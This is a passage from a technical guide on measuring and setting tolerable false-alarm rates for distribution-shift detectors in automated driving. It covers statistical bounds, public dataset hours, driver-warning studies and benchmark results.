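Driving hours also need a definition. Wang and colleagues collected 204.9 hours of recordings, and the cars were moving for 165.4 of those hours. On these recordings, a detector that never went off at a standstill would have a false-alarm rate 24% higher per moving hour than per recorded hour. Either denominator is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

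### Weighting by real exposure

A test set rarely contains light, weather and road types in the proportions that the vehicle will meet. Suppose that a test has 30 hours by day with 3 false alarms and 30 hours at night with 15. The pooled rate is 18 alarms in 60 hours, or 0.3 an hour. If the vehicles drive 85% of their hours by day and 15% at night, the rate that their owners will experience is

$$0.85 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.16 \text{ per hour.}$$

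The report should give both this weighted rate and the rate for each condition, since anyone who drives mostly at night will have a rate close to 0.5.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, work out the general form of this correction for comparing versions of a self-driving system tested in different traffic. They weight each recorded scenario by how much more or less common its kind is in the target traffic than in the test. The correction assumes that the test includes every kind of scenario that occurs in the target traffic, because weighting cannot make up for missing conditions, such as snow. It also assumes that the average result within each kind is the same in the test as in the target traffic.

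Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a rare condition with few test hours can get a large weight. Lu and colleagues show that, with ideal weights and a large sample, weighting reduces the total error only if the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds. They also cap the weights. If one condition dominates the sum, a builder would do better to record more hours of it.

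### How many alarm-free hours a claim needs

Suppose that the test drives produce no false alarms at all. The true rate may still be above zero, because the test could have been lucky. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

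$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{2.996}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

To show that a detector raises at most one false alarm per eight hours of driving, an engineer needs $3/T \le 1/8$, which means at least 24 hours of driving without a false alarm.

Many tests are far shorter. *LSRE* (2025) proposes a monitor for risky traffic situations and measures its false alarms on 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. It reports that the monitor flagged 8.29% of frames, or 0.98% after smoothing the output over time. Even if the monitor had flagged nothing, a half-hour test would only have shown that the false-alarm rate was below six per hour.

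A 24-hour test also fails many good detectors. A detector that averages one false alarm every 24 hours, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. A longer test that allows a few alarms passes good detectors more often. Passing the test in any row of the table shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one false alarm in eight hours.

| False alarms allowed | Test hours needed | Chance that a detector with one false alarm in 24 hours passes |
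|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 37% |
| 1 | 38 | 53% |
| 2 | 50 | 65% |
| 3 | 62 | 74% |
| 5 | 84 | 86% |

The engineer has to choose a row before the test. Someone who starts with the first row, sees an alarm after 20 hours and then switches to the second gives the detector an extra chance to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

### Recorded hours in public datasets

Few public datasets are long enough to measure false alarms per driving hour. The last column below gives the lowest false-alarm rate one could claim from each dataset if a detector raised no alarms on it.

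| Dataset | Recordings | Hours | Best claim with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 5.5 | one in 1.8 hours |
| Waymo Open, perception | 2,030 segments of 20 s | 11 | one in 3.8 hours |
| Waymo Open, end-to-end driving | 5,000 segments of 20 s | 28 | one in 9 hours |
| Oxford RobotCar | over 100 drives of one route | about 64 | one in 21 hours |
| BATON | 781 routes | 205 | one in 68 hours |
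| BDD100K | 100,000 clips of 40 s | about 1,100 | one in 370 hours |

In practice the claims would be weaker because some recordings are needed for the reference set and for setting the threshold. The nuScenes validation split alone, with 150 scenes, could not establish a rate below 3.6 alarms an hour.

Published hour counts need checking. *ARETE* (2026), a paper on road maps, lists nuScenes at about 15 hours. That is the length of the 84 original recordings from which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked the scenes for *nuScenes*. The 1,000 scenes, at 20 seconds each, total only about 5.5 hours. Sun and colleagues described 1,150 scenes, or 6.4 hours, in the Waymo dataset, and Waymo now lists 2,030 perception segments. A builder can't run a perception network on Waymo's 574 hours of motion data, because they include camera images only as embeddings, lists of numbers that another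 network has already computed.

Maddern and colleagues report that the Oxford recordings cover 1,010 km but don't state the hours. Their stereo camera has three lenses that each take 16 images a second, so its 11,070,651 images amount to 64 hours. The length calculated from the car's position record, which has 50 entries a second, is also 64 hours, while the laser scanners' counts give about 71.

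*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) has by far the most hours, with clips from more than 50,000 separate rides that drivers uploaded. Most work on its images uses only the labelled frame at the tenth second of each clip. Single frames can't be merged into alarms, so a test of alarms per hour would have to run on the videos. About half of the clips are from night-time, so the alarm rate must be weighted by time of day.

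RobotCar has enough hours but covers only one route. Maddern and colleagues also wiped the lenses before every drive, so tests on RobotCar will undercount alarms caused by dirt. BATON comes closest to naturalistic driving of the right length, and its road video was recorded at 20 frames a second. Wang and colleagues release the raw video only to people whose identity they have checked, and publish embeddings for everyone else.

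Many builders will need to use their own recordings, because even the larger Waymo set contains very little night driving. In the 2019 release, 102 of the 1,000 training and validation scenes were recorded at night, which is 34 minutes in total. Even if a detector raised no alarms in those scenes, the result could only show that its night-time false-alarm rate was below about five an hour.

### Why alarms cluster by drive

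The $3/T$ bound assumes that alarms are independent, but false alarms usually have causes that last or recur. A smear on the lens stays until someone cleans it, and a car driving west in the evening faces low sun for half an hour. A vehicle on a fixed route passes the same odd-looking bridge every day.

The truck data suggest that warning rates can differ greatly between vehicles. Svenson and colleagues report 0.23 stationary-object warnings an hour, with a standard error of 0.1 over 69 trucks. If they computed the standard error in the usual way, the standard deviation between trucks was about 0.83, more than three times the mean. Since rates can't be negative, a few trucks must have had very high rates. For the other manufacturer's system, the mean was 0.07 and the standard deviation only about half the mean. Typical triggers were overpasses, overhead signs, and guardrails on curves, which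 a truck on a regular route would pass repeatedly. Svenson and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention a misaligned radar as one possibility, which would affect a single truck for months.

When alarms cluster, an engineer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. Suppose that a test has ten drives of two hours each. Six drives have no false alarm, three have one, and one has nine. That is 12 alarms in 20 hours, or 0.6 an hour. The steps are:

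1. Draw ten drives at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some drives come up twice and others not at all.
2. Add up the alarms and the hours of the drawn drives and divide.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

About 35% of draws leave out the bad drive, and these give a rate of around 0.15 or 0.2 alarms an hour. Draws that include it twice give about 1.0. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.5 alarms an hour, about twice as wide as the interval of 0.31 to 1.05 obtained by treating the 12 alarms as independent.

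Each drive enters the draw with its own hours, so drives can differ in length. If the rate is weighted, the engineer applies the weights within every draw. If each vehicle has its own camera and faults, the engineer should draw vehicles instead of drives. For nuScenes, the unit is the recording, not the scene, because the 1,000 scenes come from only 84 recordings. Ten drives are too few for the method. The result here depends on a single bad drive, and this test can't show whether such drives make up 2% or 30% of the total.

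Resampling also fails when there are no alarms, because every resample then has none. An upper bound can instead be calculated from the number of drives. With no alarms in $n$ independent drives, the 95% upper bound on the share of drives that contain an alarm is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. If the 24 alarm-free hours come from 48 half-hour drives, this bound is 6%. If they come from three eight-hour drives, it is 63%. For the same number of hours, many short drives by different vehicles on different days are better evidence than a few long ones.

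### How the measurement goes wrong

If neighbouring frames are divided between the reference and test sets, the false-alarm rate on the test set looks almost as low as on the reference set, then jumps on the first new drive. To detect this before a new drive, the engineer can plot the false-alarm rate against each test frame's distance from the nearest reference frame. If test frames within about 60 m of a reference frame have far fewer false alarms than the others, the split is probably leaking.

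*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) suggests deliberately leaking data as another check. Leaking 10–20% of the images into a clean split sharply raised an object detector's measured performance, but doing so in a split that was already leaking never raised it by more than 5%. For a shift detector, the equivalent is to add a tenth of the test frames to the reference set and rebuild the detector. If the false-alarm rate on the remaining test frames falls sharply, the split was probably clean. If it hardly changes, either the split was already leaking or the detector handles new drives so well that the extra frames make no difference. Only testing on recordings from a new place can distinguish these two explanations.

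Choosing clips because they are interesting distorts the rate in a different way. Caesar and colleagues looked for busy traffic, rare objects, risky situations and difficult manoeuvres. Most of the resulting data come from intersections, and the original recordings average 16 km/h. An engineer can notice this by comparing speeds and road types with the logs of the vehicles that will carry the detector. Weighting by exposure corrects the proportions of day and night, or of city and motorway, but it can't correct for choosing scenes because they contain an ambulance. Even within "city, by day, dry", the test scenes differ from ordinary ones, which breaks the second assumption of Lu and colleagues.

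Short clips also inflate the alarm count, because each clip includes alarms that were already under way when it began as well as those that start within it. With 20-second clips, the count rises by 10% if alarms last two seconds and is four times as high if they last a minute, as in a long tunnel. Leaving out alarms that are already active in a clip's first frame corrects most of this.

When a threshold has been reset on the test data, the false-alarm rate or the detection rate usually matches its target exactly. Thresholds fixed beforehand miss by a little, like the 2.3% for a target of 2%, or by a lot. Published figures at 95% detection nearly always use reset thresholds, including the one from Yatbaz and colleagues, who set the threshold using the labels of their test frames. At that threshold, their best monitor flagged 75.9% of error-free frames, with a standard deviation of only 1.3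 percentage points over three training runs. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it flagged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The averages are not comparable because the two thresholds catch different shares of errors, but a builder has to accept a spread like the second.

Repeated testing has the same effect more slowly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* lists it as a form of leakage because every evaluation gives the developers some information about the test set. One of the engineers in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* blamed constant re-splitting for leaving no valid test set. The sign of this leakage is that the false-alarm rate falls with each version on the old test drives but stays the same on newly recorded ones.

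## How many alarms an hour can be tolerated

The tolerable number of false alarms an hour depends mostly on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm that adds an entry to a log does almost no harm, while one that stops a car on a motorway can cause a crash.

Suppose that real hazards occur $h$ times an hour and that the detector catches a share $c$ of them. Each hazard caught avoids an average loss of $G$, and each false alarm costs $K$. The detector does more good than harm only if its false-alarm rate $F$ satisfies

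$$F < \frac{c\,h\,G}{K}.$$

If hazards occur once every 1,000 hours, the detector catches 95% of them, and $G$ is 1,000 times $K$, the limit is about one false alarm an hour. If the alarm makes the car brake hard instead of sounding a tone, $K$ might be 100 times larger, and the limit for the same detector drops to one every 105 hours.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, because a stricter threshold might do better. *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, by Nadler, Young and Fisher, shows how to compare thresholds for a system that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. In its example, a bus has 10 encounters with pedestrians on a collision course and 100 harmless encounters in 100 miles. When a pedestrian is on a collision course, the bus hits them in 0.1% of cases if the system warns the driver and in 10% if it doesn't. A false alarm leads to a collision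 in 1% of cases, and each collision costs $2 million. All of these values are illustrative. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a collision after only 0.1% of false alarms.

| Threshold | Threats missed | False alarms | Expected cost, 1% | Expected cost, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 2 | $456,000 | $420,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 3 | $278,000 | $224,000 |
| Loose | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 | $79,800 |

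The medium threshold is best when false alarms are dangerous, but if they are one-tenth as dangerous, the loose threshold is best by a wide margin, even though it produces 20 false alarms in 100 miles. Nadler and colleagues also expect the collision probabilities to change as drivers get used to the mix of correct and false warnings. Neither column includes this effect.

### A warning tone or voice

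Lerner, Dekker and colleagues (1996) tested how many needless warnings drivers would tolerate in *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They fitted the cars of 15 people with equipment that sounded alarms at random times. The participants, who were aged 26 to 56 and normally drove at least eight hours a week, drove as usual for nine weeks.

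No collision-warning system was running, so the researchers used a small blue light on the passenger's side to mark which alarms were real. For a real alarm, the light blinked along with the sound, and the driver earned $4 by pressing a button in time. For a needless alarm, the light stayed off, and pressing the button cost the driver $1. Drivers therefore had to look away from the road to check each alarm, as they might with a real warning. There were three real alarms a week, all within the first eight hours of driving.

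The needless alarms came at four different average rates. Most were a rapid beep at 75 decibels, but in one condition a recorded male voice repeated "check light". Every participant began with a practice week at one tone an hour, then went through the five conditions below in varying order. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the participants' reported driving time of about 13 hours a week.

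| Needless alarms | Weeks | Needless alarms in 13 hours | Share of all alarms that were real | Mean acceptability (5 = midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tones an hour | 1 | 52 | 5% | Below 5 |
| One voice message an hour | 1 | 13 | 19% | Below 5 |
| One tone an hour | 1 | 13 | 19% | Above 5 |
| One tone in four hours | 2 | 3.3 | 48% | Above 5 |
| One tone in eight hours | 3 | 1.6 | 65% | Above 5 |

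Participants rated their annoyance every day on a scale from 1 (not annoying at all) through 5 (tolerable) to 9 (extremely annoying). At the end of each week they also rated their annoyance for the whole week. They then rated how acceptable they would find a crash-warning system that gave false alarms at that week's rate, from 1 (unacceptable) through 5 (can't tell) to 9 (highly acceptable).

Average daily annoyance was highest with four tones an hour (3.85) and lowest in the practice week (2.33). Drivers found four tones an hour significantly more annoying than tones at any lower rate, and a voice alert once an hour significantly more annoying than a tone at the same rate. Weekly ratings followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

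Only two conditions, four tones an hour and the hourly voice, fell below the midpoint for acceptability. Drivers rated both significantly less acceptable than one tone in four or eight hours. The other conditions averaged between 5.87 and 6.79. In the final interviews, eight of the 15 participants said the voice was more annoying, and a few felt very strongly about it. Some passengers mimicked it.

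The average annoyance ratings are low because a third of the participants were hardly bothered by any of the alarms, giving overall ratings of 2 or less. In the more annoying conditions, 40–50% of ratings were "tolerable" or worse, and even in the least annoying ones, about 15% of daily ratings and 25–30% of weekly ratings were. A car company that planned for the average driver would therefore annoy many of its customers.

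Lerner and colleagues concluded that tones should not sound much more often than once an hour, and that even one an hour might not be broadly acceptable. They considered an hourly voice message clearly unacceptable, and found the annoyance at one tone in four or eight hours "rather minimal and acceptable". They expected their method to underestimate annoyance, since participants knew that the alarms were harmless and temporary, whereas a real false collision warning can be frightening. The study is therefore stronger evidence that four an hour is too many than that one in eight hours is acceptable. Ratings showed no sign that people got used to the alarms over the nine weeks, but the rate changed every one to three weeks.

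### Collision warnings in ordinary driving

Field tests of warning systems lack this control over the rate, but their alarms come from sensors on actual roads. NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005) describes 96 people in Michigan who each used a Buick as their own car for three or four weeks. The car's radar system warned them when they were about to hit something ahead. After the first 15 drivers, the researchers had to recalibrate the warning software, and 66 people drove with the final version.

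These 66 drivers received 1.1 urgent warnings per 100 miles, or about ten each over three weeks. At an average speed of 30 mph, that would be about one warning every three hours. When people drove without cruise control, 36% of the warnings were for stationary objects that were never in the car's path, such as signs, mailboxes and overpasses. Of 240 warnings about stationary objects, one was for a vehicle in the way.

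The researchers looked for warnings that might have helped to prevent a crash, such as those where the driver had been looking elsewhere or braked hard afterwards. They found 13 in about 78,000 miles with the system switched on, which is fewer than one in 50 of the warnings.

About 45% of drivers said they would probably or definitely buy the system with a new car, but most were unwilling to pay $1,000. The two most common requests were for fewer false and nuisance alarms and for a way to turn the system off in some traffic. Acceptance wasn't significantly related to how many warnings a driver had received. Drivers found warnings about a slower or braking vehicle in their own lane most useful, so the cause of a warning may matter as much as the rate.

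Warning rates varied much more widely in the truck study by Svenson and colleagues. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account of the same 150 trucks, which had systems from two manufacturers, A and B.

| Type of activation | Per driving hour, A and B | False, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 0.006 and 0.003 | 0.4% and 27% |
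| Urgent collision warning | 0.03 and 0.02 | 4% and 15% |
| Stationary-object warning | 0.23 and 0.07 | 98% and 97% |
| Following too closely | 7.2 and 4.3 | 3% and 0.7% |
| Leaving the lane | 2.4 and 14.5 | 2% and 1% |

In this table, "false" means that the sensor was tracking the wrong thing, such as a bridge or a vehicle in another lane. Few lane warnings were false in this sense, but in 76% of cases for A and 65% for B, the driver had crossed the line on purpose without signaling, so the warning was correct but useless to them. Adding these cases to the false ones gives about two needless lane warnings an hour for A and nearly ten for B.

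A button in the cab let drivers silence the lane warnings for up to 15 minutes. About two-thirds of the drivers used it less than once in two hours, and 4% never used it. But 13% pressed it more than twice an hour, and some of them kept the warnings off almost permanently. Others silenced the warnings while a colleague was asleep in the cab. Many drivers evidently tolerated far more than one needless warning an hour, at least when they understood the cause. A substantial minority turned the warnings off and so lost the correct ones too.

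### How many of the alarms are real

With a rare hazard, almost all alarms are false even if the detector has a low false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{c\,h}{c\,h + F}.$$

Suppose again that a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours and that the detector catches 95% of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | 4,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
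| One an hour | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| One in eight hours | 125 | 1 in 130 |
| One in 100 hours | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| One in 1,000 hours | 1 | About half |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught every hazard and gave only one false alarm every eight hours, only one alarm in 126 would be real. Someone who drives 13 hours a week would take about a year and a half to cover 1,000 hours, and would hear about 125 false alarms before the first real one.

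For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one every 1,050 hours. With two-second alarms at ten frames a second, the detector could falsely flag only one frame in 1.9 million. To demonstrate such a rate, an engineer would need nearly 3,200 hours of driving without a false alarm.

The result depends on how a hazard is defined. The rows above count only events that call for a different response from the vehicle or the driver. Counting every perception error beyond the written tolerance would raise the base rate. With one such error in ten hours, the same detection rate and one false alarm in eight hours, 43% of the alarms would be justified. A reviewer who labels recordings by the output standard could therefore find the detector fairly precise, while the driver hears many warnings about errors that made no difference to the drive.

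### How drivers respond when most warnings are needless

Nadler and colleagues separate needless warnings into two kinds. An unnecessary warning has a cause that the driver can see, such as a pedestrian walking towards the bus but waving it on. A false alarm, in their narrower sense, seems random to the driver.

Drivers seem to treat unnecessary warnings differently from false ones. According to the review, Lees and Lee (2007) found in a simulator that people trusted a system more after unnecessary warnings than after random ones, and braked more when a critical situation arose. Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) found that older participants counted fewer warnings as false when they could see a reason for them. In two surveys by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 43% and 61% of drivers had received warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21% and 12% disliked these warnings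 or found them annoying. Nadler and colleagues suggest that many of these warnings were unnecessary rather than false.

False alarms also change how people drive. Maltz and Shinar (2004) found that a high false-alarm rate caused more needless braking. Wickens and Dixon (2007) showed that as warnings become less reliable, people eventually perform worse with them than without them. But Bliss and Acton (2003) found that drivers for whom half the alarms were false crashed less often than drivers who had 25% false alarms or none. Nadler and colleagues think that the drivers with the less reliable system trusted it less and so paid more attention to the road. In most rows of the table above, at least 99% of alarms are false, far more than in this experiment, so it gives little reason to expect a benefit at such rates.

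In the Michigan field test, drivers looked at the road and judged for themselves whether to brake when a warning sounded. They braked after 88% of the warnings about a vehicle that stayed in their lane, but after only 30% of the warnings in situations that drivers usually resolve by changing lanes or turning. Checking the road works when the cause of the warning is visible through the windscreen.

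### Applying the warning studies to a shift detector

Drivers usually can't see what caused a shift detector's alarm. If freshly painted lane lines produce unusual activations, the driver hears a tone on a clearly marked road, and the alarm will seem random. The experiment by Lerner and colleagues is therefore a closer match than the collision-warning field tests, because its drivers also couldn't tell why a needless alarm had sounded.

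In other respects their experiment was much easier on the driver. Participants could check each alarm by glancing at a lamp, whereas nobody can inspect a network's activations while driving. They also had three real alarms a week, each worth $4. Even at four needless tones an hour, which drivers rejected, about 5% of alarms were real. If a shift detector gave one false alarm in eight hours, in a car that meets a real hazard once in 1,000 hours, less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Drivers accepted this rate of needless tones when most alarms were real, so they might not accept it from a shift detector.

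Another difference is that the experiment's alarms sounded at random times, while a shift detector's alarms cluster. An average of one alarm every eight hours could mean eight in a single evening drive into low sun, then none for two months. A driver would probably remember the car malfunctioning that evening. A limit for warnings should therefore cover the worst drives as well as the average, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of drives contain two or more false alarms.

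A reasonable starting limit is one tone every eight hours, with a lower limit for spoken messages. There is also a case for giving the driver no warning at all. NHTSA's *Development and Validation of Functional Definitions and Evaluation Procedures* (1999) proposed that a collision-warning system should alert the driver only when a vigilant passenger would be alarmed. Most of the conditions that disturb a network's activations would not alarm a passenger watching the road. If the driver is relying on lane keeping, a warning might still be useful as a signal to stop doing so, but only if the driver believes it.

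### A request to take over

When an automated system asks the driver to take over, the driver has to respond because the system is about to stop driving. Someone who was reading has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and take the wheel. A false request therefore disrupts the driver more than a needless tone does, so the tolerable rate should be lower than the rate drivers accept for tones.

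The time lost is a minor drawback. If a driver drives manually for five minutes after each false request, one request an hour removes about 8% of the automated driving time, and one every eight hours removes 1%. The risk of the handover itself is likely to matter more. Suppose one in 100 missed hazards leads to a crash, a driver who takes over in time always prevents it, and one in 10,000 needless handovers causes a crash of the same severity. Then $G$ is 100 times $K$, and with a hazard every 1,000 hours, the inequality above puts the limit at one false request every 10.5 hours. If one in 1,000 needless handovers causes such a crash, the limit is one every 105 hours.

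These probabilities are invented, and a builder would have to estimate them for the actual vehicle, its drivers and its roads. The handover risk is the one to measure first, because a tenfold error in it changes the limit tenfold, while improving the detector's catch rate from 95% to 100% changes the limit by only about 5%.

Frequent false requests could also make each handover worse. A driver who expects the request to be false may take the wheel without checking the road properly, then hand control back at once. If this happens during a real hazard, the alarm achieves nothing. False requests can therefore make later, correct ones less useful, and a limit that ignores this effect allows too many false alarms.

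### Automatic slowing and stopping

The truck study measured the rate of needless automatic braking. The researchers reviewed all 264 automatic brakings and classed nine as false. Manufacturer A's system braked falsely once in 38,605 hours of driving, and B's did so eight times in 11,758 hours, or about once in 1,500 hours. One event gives only a rough estimate of A's rate. Assuming independent alarms, as in the $3/T$ bound, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about one in 8,100 hours.

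The false brakings were short and mostly weak. A's lasted 0.1 seconds, and the truck sped up slightly because the driver kept a foot on the accelerator. B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average, with a mean peak deceleration of 0.15 g, and the trucks lost 2.9 mph. Even so, the researchers notified the NHTSA office that investigates vehicle defects. Svenson and colleagues warn that braking without cause could create a critical situation. On a bus, hard braking could injure standing passengers.

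A shift detector that raises one false alarm every eight hours of driving would trigger needless braking about 180 times as often as B's trucks, the worse of these two systems. A hypothetical fleet of 600 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly 750 times a day with this detector, about four times a day at the rate of B's trucks, and about once a week at A's rate.

The braking could also last far longer than emergency braking, which ends when the radar loses track of the object. A shift alarm lasts as long as the unusual condition does, so if a car stops whenever its detector is in alarm, a false alarm from a dirty lens leaves it at the roadside until someone cleans the lens. A driverless car has nobody on board to override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

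A higher false-alarm rate is tolerable when the car's response is gentler. A false alarm that only makes the car leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead has almost no effect on the occupants. Slowing from 130 to 110 km/h for one minute adds about nine seconds to the trip, though the traffic behind has to react. A false alarm that stops the car in a live lane is harder to tolerate. A builder should therefore set a separate limit for each response. For hard braking, the rate of one in 1,500 hours observed on the trucks is a more sensible reference point than any of the rates that Lerner and colleagues tested.

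### A call to a remote operator

If an alarm calls a person in a control room, the limit depends on how many people the company is willing to employ. In a hypothetical fleet of 600 vehicles, all on the road at the same time, one false alarm per vehicle-hour produces 600 calls an hour. If each call takes one minute, ten operators would be busy without a break. At 45 alarms per vehicle-hour, which a detector reaches by flagging 2.5% of frames in two-second alarms, the fleet needs 450 operators, or three for every four vehicles.

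The last column of the table again assumes that hazards occur once per 1,000 hours and that the detector catches 95% of them. The whole fleet then produces only 0.57 real alarms an hour.

| False alarms per vehicle | Calls an hour | Operators fully occupied | Working hours between real hazards, per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight hours | 75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| One an hour | 600 | 10 | 18 |
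| Four an hour | 2,400 | 40 | 70 |
| 45 an hour | 27,000 | 450 | 790 |

At one alarm an hour, an operator answers about 1,050 calls for each real hazard and sees a real hazard roughly once every two shifts. By the time one comes up, the operator may well be dismissing calls out of habit. At 45 alarms an hour, a full-time operator would see a real hazard about twice a year.

Calls don't arrive evenly, so a company needs more staff than the table suggests. If ten operators had ten operators' worth of work, the queue would keep growing whenever calls bunched together. If calls arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, as queueing formulas usually assume, 12 operators would leave about 45% of callers waiting for that workload, and 16 would leave about 6%. At one false alarm in eight hours, four operators would leave about 4% waiting.

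These formulas assume that vehicles raise alarms independently, but low sun and sudden rain affect many vehicles at once. If 200 vehicles called within a few seconds, 16 operators would need over 12 minutes to answer them all, and a vehicle facing a real hazard could be anywhere in the queue. The peak rate during the worst quarter of an hour is therefore a better basis for staffing than the daily average. If a vehicle stops while it waits, a false alarm has the same consequences as an automatic stop and also takes up an operator's time.

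The one-minute call length is also an assumption. Just looking at a camera image might take an operator 15 seconds, while guiding the vehicle around an obstacle could take several minutes. The number of operators needed is proportional to the average call length.

### A silent log entry

A detector that only writes to a log does not disturb anyone on the road, so storage and reviewers' time limit its alarm rate. Lerner and colleagues' equipment saved 50 seconds of video for each alarm. At that length, a detector that raised 45 well-separated alarms an hour would save more than 37 minutes of every hour, and its alarms would do little to narrow down the footage.

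At one false alarm an hour, the fleet of 600 vehicles driving ten hours a day would log 6,000 clips a day, or 83 hours of video. Reviewers could watch a random sample, as the truck researchers did with their most common warnings, which would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. But random sampling is a poor way to find real hazards, because only about six of the day's 6,000 clips would show one. A reviewer who watched 100 random clips would have about a one in eleven chance of seeing any.

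Reviewers looking for hazards should start with the highest scores. The threshold then matters less, since it only determines how many lower-scoring events are logged. The detector can use a loose threshold for logging and a much stricter one for anything that affects the vehicle or its driver. These uses need separate limits, and an engineer who quotes the detector's false-alarm rate has to say which threshold it refers to.

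## What tests on public driving image datasets report

Researchers usually test shift detectors on still images from public driving datasets, so they report results as shares of images, objects or pixels rather than alarms per hour. The broadest benchmark, by Keser and colleagues, covers 19 image networks, five ways of modelling familiar activations and 12 datasets.

### German streets against rain, fog and lost cargo

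Most of these tests use Cityscapes for both the reference set and the familiar test images, which are its 500 validation images from other cities. The shifted images are either altered copies of Cityscapes images or pictures from other datasets. The conference paper describes the same set-up for ACDC, but the longer preprint by Keser and colleagues describes using ACDC's own clear-weather images as both the reference set and the familiar test set. If the preprint is right, the ACDC results are the cleanest, because the familiar and shifted images come from one dataset.

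The activations come from four families of general-purpose image networks. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in words. Two of the five models of familiar activations measure the angle between a new image's activations and those of the reference images, or their mean. The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary that leaves most reference images on one side. The other two models are a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

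A normalizing flow is a learned, reversible function $g$ that stretches and bends the space of activations until the reference images look like a standard Gaussian cloud. The density at a new image's activations $a$ is then

$$p(a) = \mathcal{N}\big(g(a) \mid 0, I\big)\,\big|\det J_g(a)\big|,$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Its determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches the space at that point. The detector flags images with a low density. If $g$ could only shift, rotate and rescale, the flow would rank images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Because it can also bend the space, it can follow a cloud of familiar activations with a more complicated shape.

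The best overall results came from a flow fitted to the activations of Swin-B, the larger of two image encoders from Grounding DINO. FPR95 here is a miss rate, the share of shifted images that the detector fails to flag.

| Shifted images | What they show | FPR95 | Shifted images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo-Synrain | Computed raindrops on the lens | 0.00 | 100% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | Computed fog | 0.00 | 100% |
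| Foggy Cityscapes, light | Computed fog | 0.36 | 64% |
| Bravo-Synflare | Computed lens flare | 0.05 | 95% |
| Bravo-Synobj | Objects inserted by a generative model | 0.02 | 98% |
| Lost and Found | Real cargo, cones and other obstacles | 0.16 | 84% |
| ACDC night | Real darkness | 0.02 | 98% |
| ACDC snow | Real snow | 0.04 | 96% |
| ACDC fog | Real fog | 0.08 | 92% |
| ACDC rain | Real wet roads, mostly after the rain | 0.35 | 65% |
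| Indian Driving Dataset | Indian roads, with other objects and weather | 0.00 | 100% |

The paper's comparison with older methods gives 0.02 instead of 0.00 for the computed rain, which makes no practical difference.

The choice of density model matters as much as the choice of network. With the same Swin-B activations, the detector missed 83% of the images with inserted objects when it used the average angle, 58% with the Gaussian mixture and 2% with the flow. But CLIP's largest network missed fewer of the Lost and Found images with a mixture (23%) than with a flow (37%). Anyone who picks the best of the 95 combinations of network and density model from the published results has used the test sets to choose it, so its error on new shifted images will probably be somewhat higher.

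### The 5% in every row

Each detector flags 5% of the familiar images regardless of its FPR95, because the evaluation sets the threshold at that rate. In the Cityscapes tests, this is 25 of the 500 validation images. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.00 on computed rain therefore flags every rainy image and one dry image in 20. On the road, that rate would produce the 1,800 flagged frames an hour calculated earlier, or 90 two-second alarms.

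On dense fog and computed rain, the flow's AUROC rounds to 1.00, so a stricter threshold could probably flag fewer familiar images, perhaps far fewer, without missing many shifted ones. The published figures don't show how many fewer. An engineer would want to know what share of shifted images the detector still flags when it flags only 0.1% of familiar ones, but 500 images are too few to set that threshold.

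Those 500 images are too few to show that a detector meets the starting limit of one tone every eight hours. If a detector flagged none of them, the $3/n$ bound would put the true share of flagged frames below 0.6%, assuming that the images are independent. That bound still allows 216 flagged frames an hour, or about 11 two-second alarms, which is nearly 90 times the limit.

The 5% is also exact only because Keser and colleagues set the threshold on the test images. As with other thresholds reset this way, the share could be quite different on the next drive.

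### Is a flagged wet road a false alarm?

The detector let through 35% of the ACDC rain images, apparently its worst result on real images. Keser and colleagues treat this as a weakness, which fits their aim of flagging any departure from the reference set. But most of these images show wet asphalt and leftover moisture, and a decent perception network may handle both. If it does, the 65% of images that the detector flagged are false alarms by the output standard, and a lower FPR95 would have meant more false alarms.

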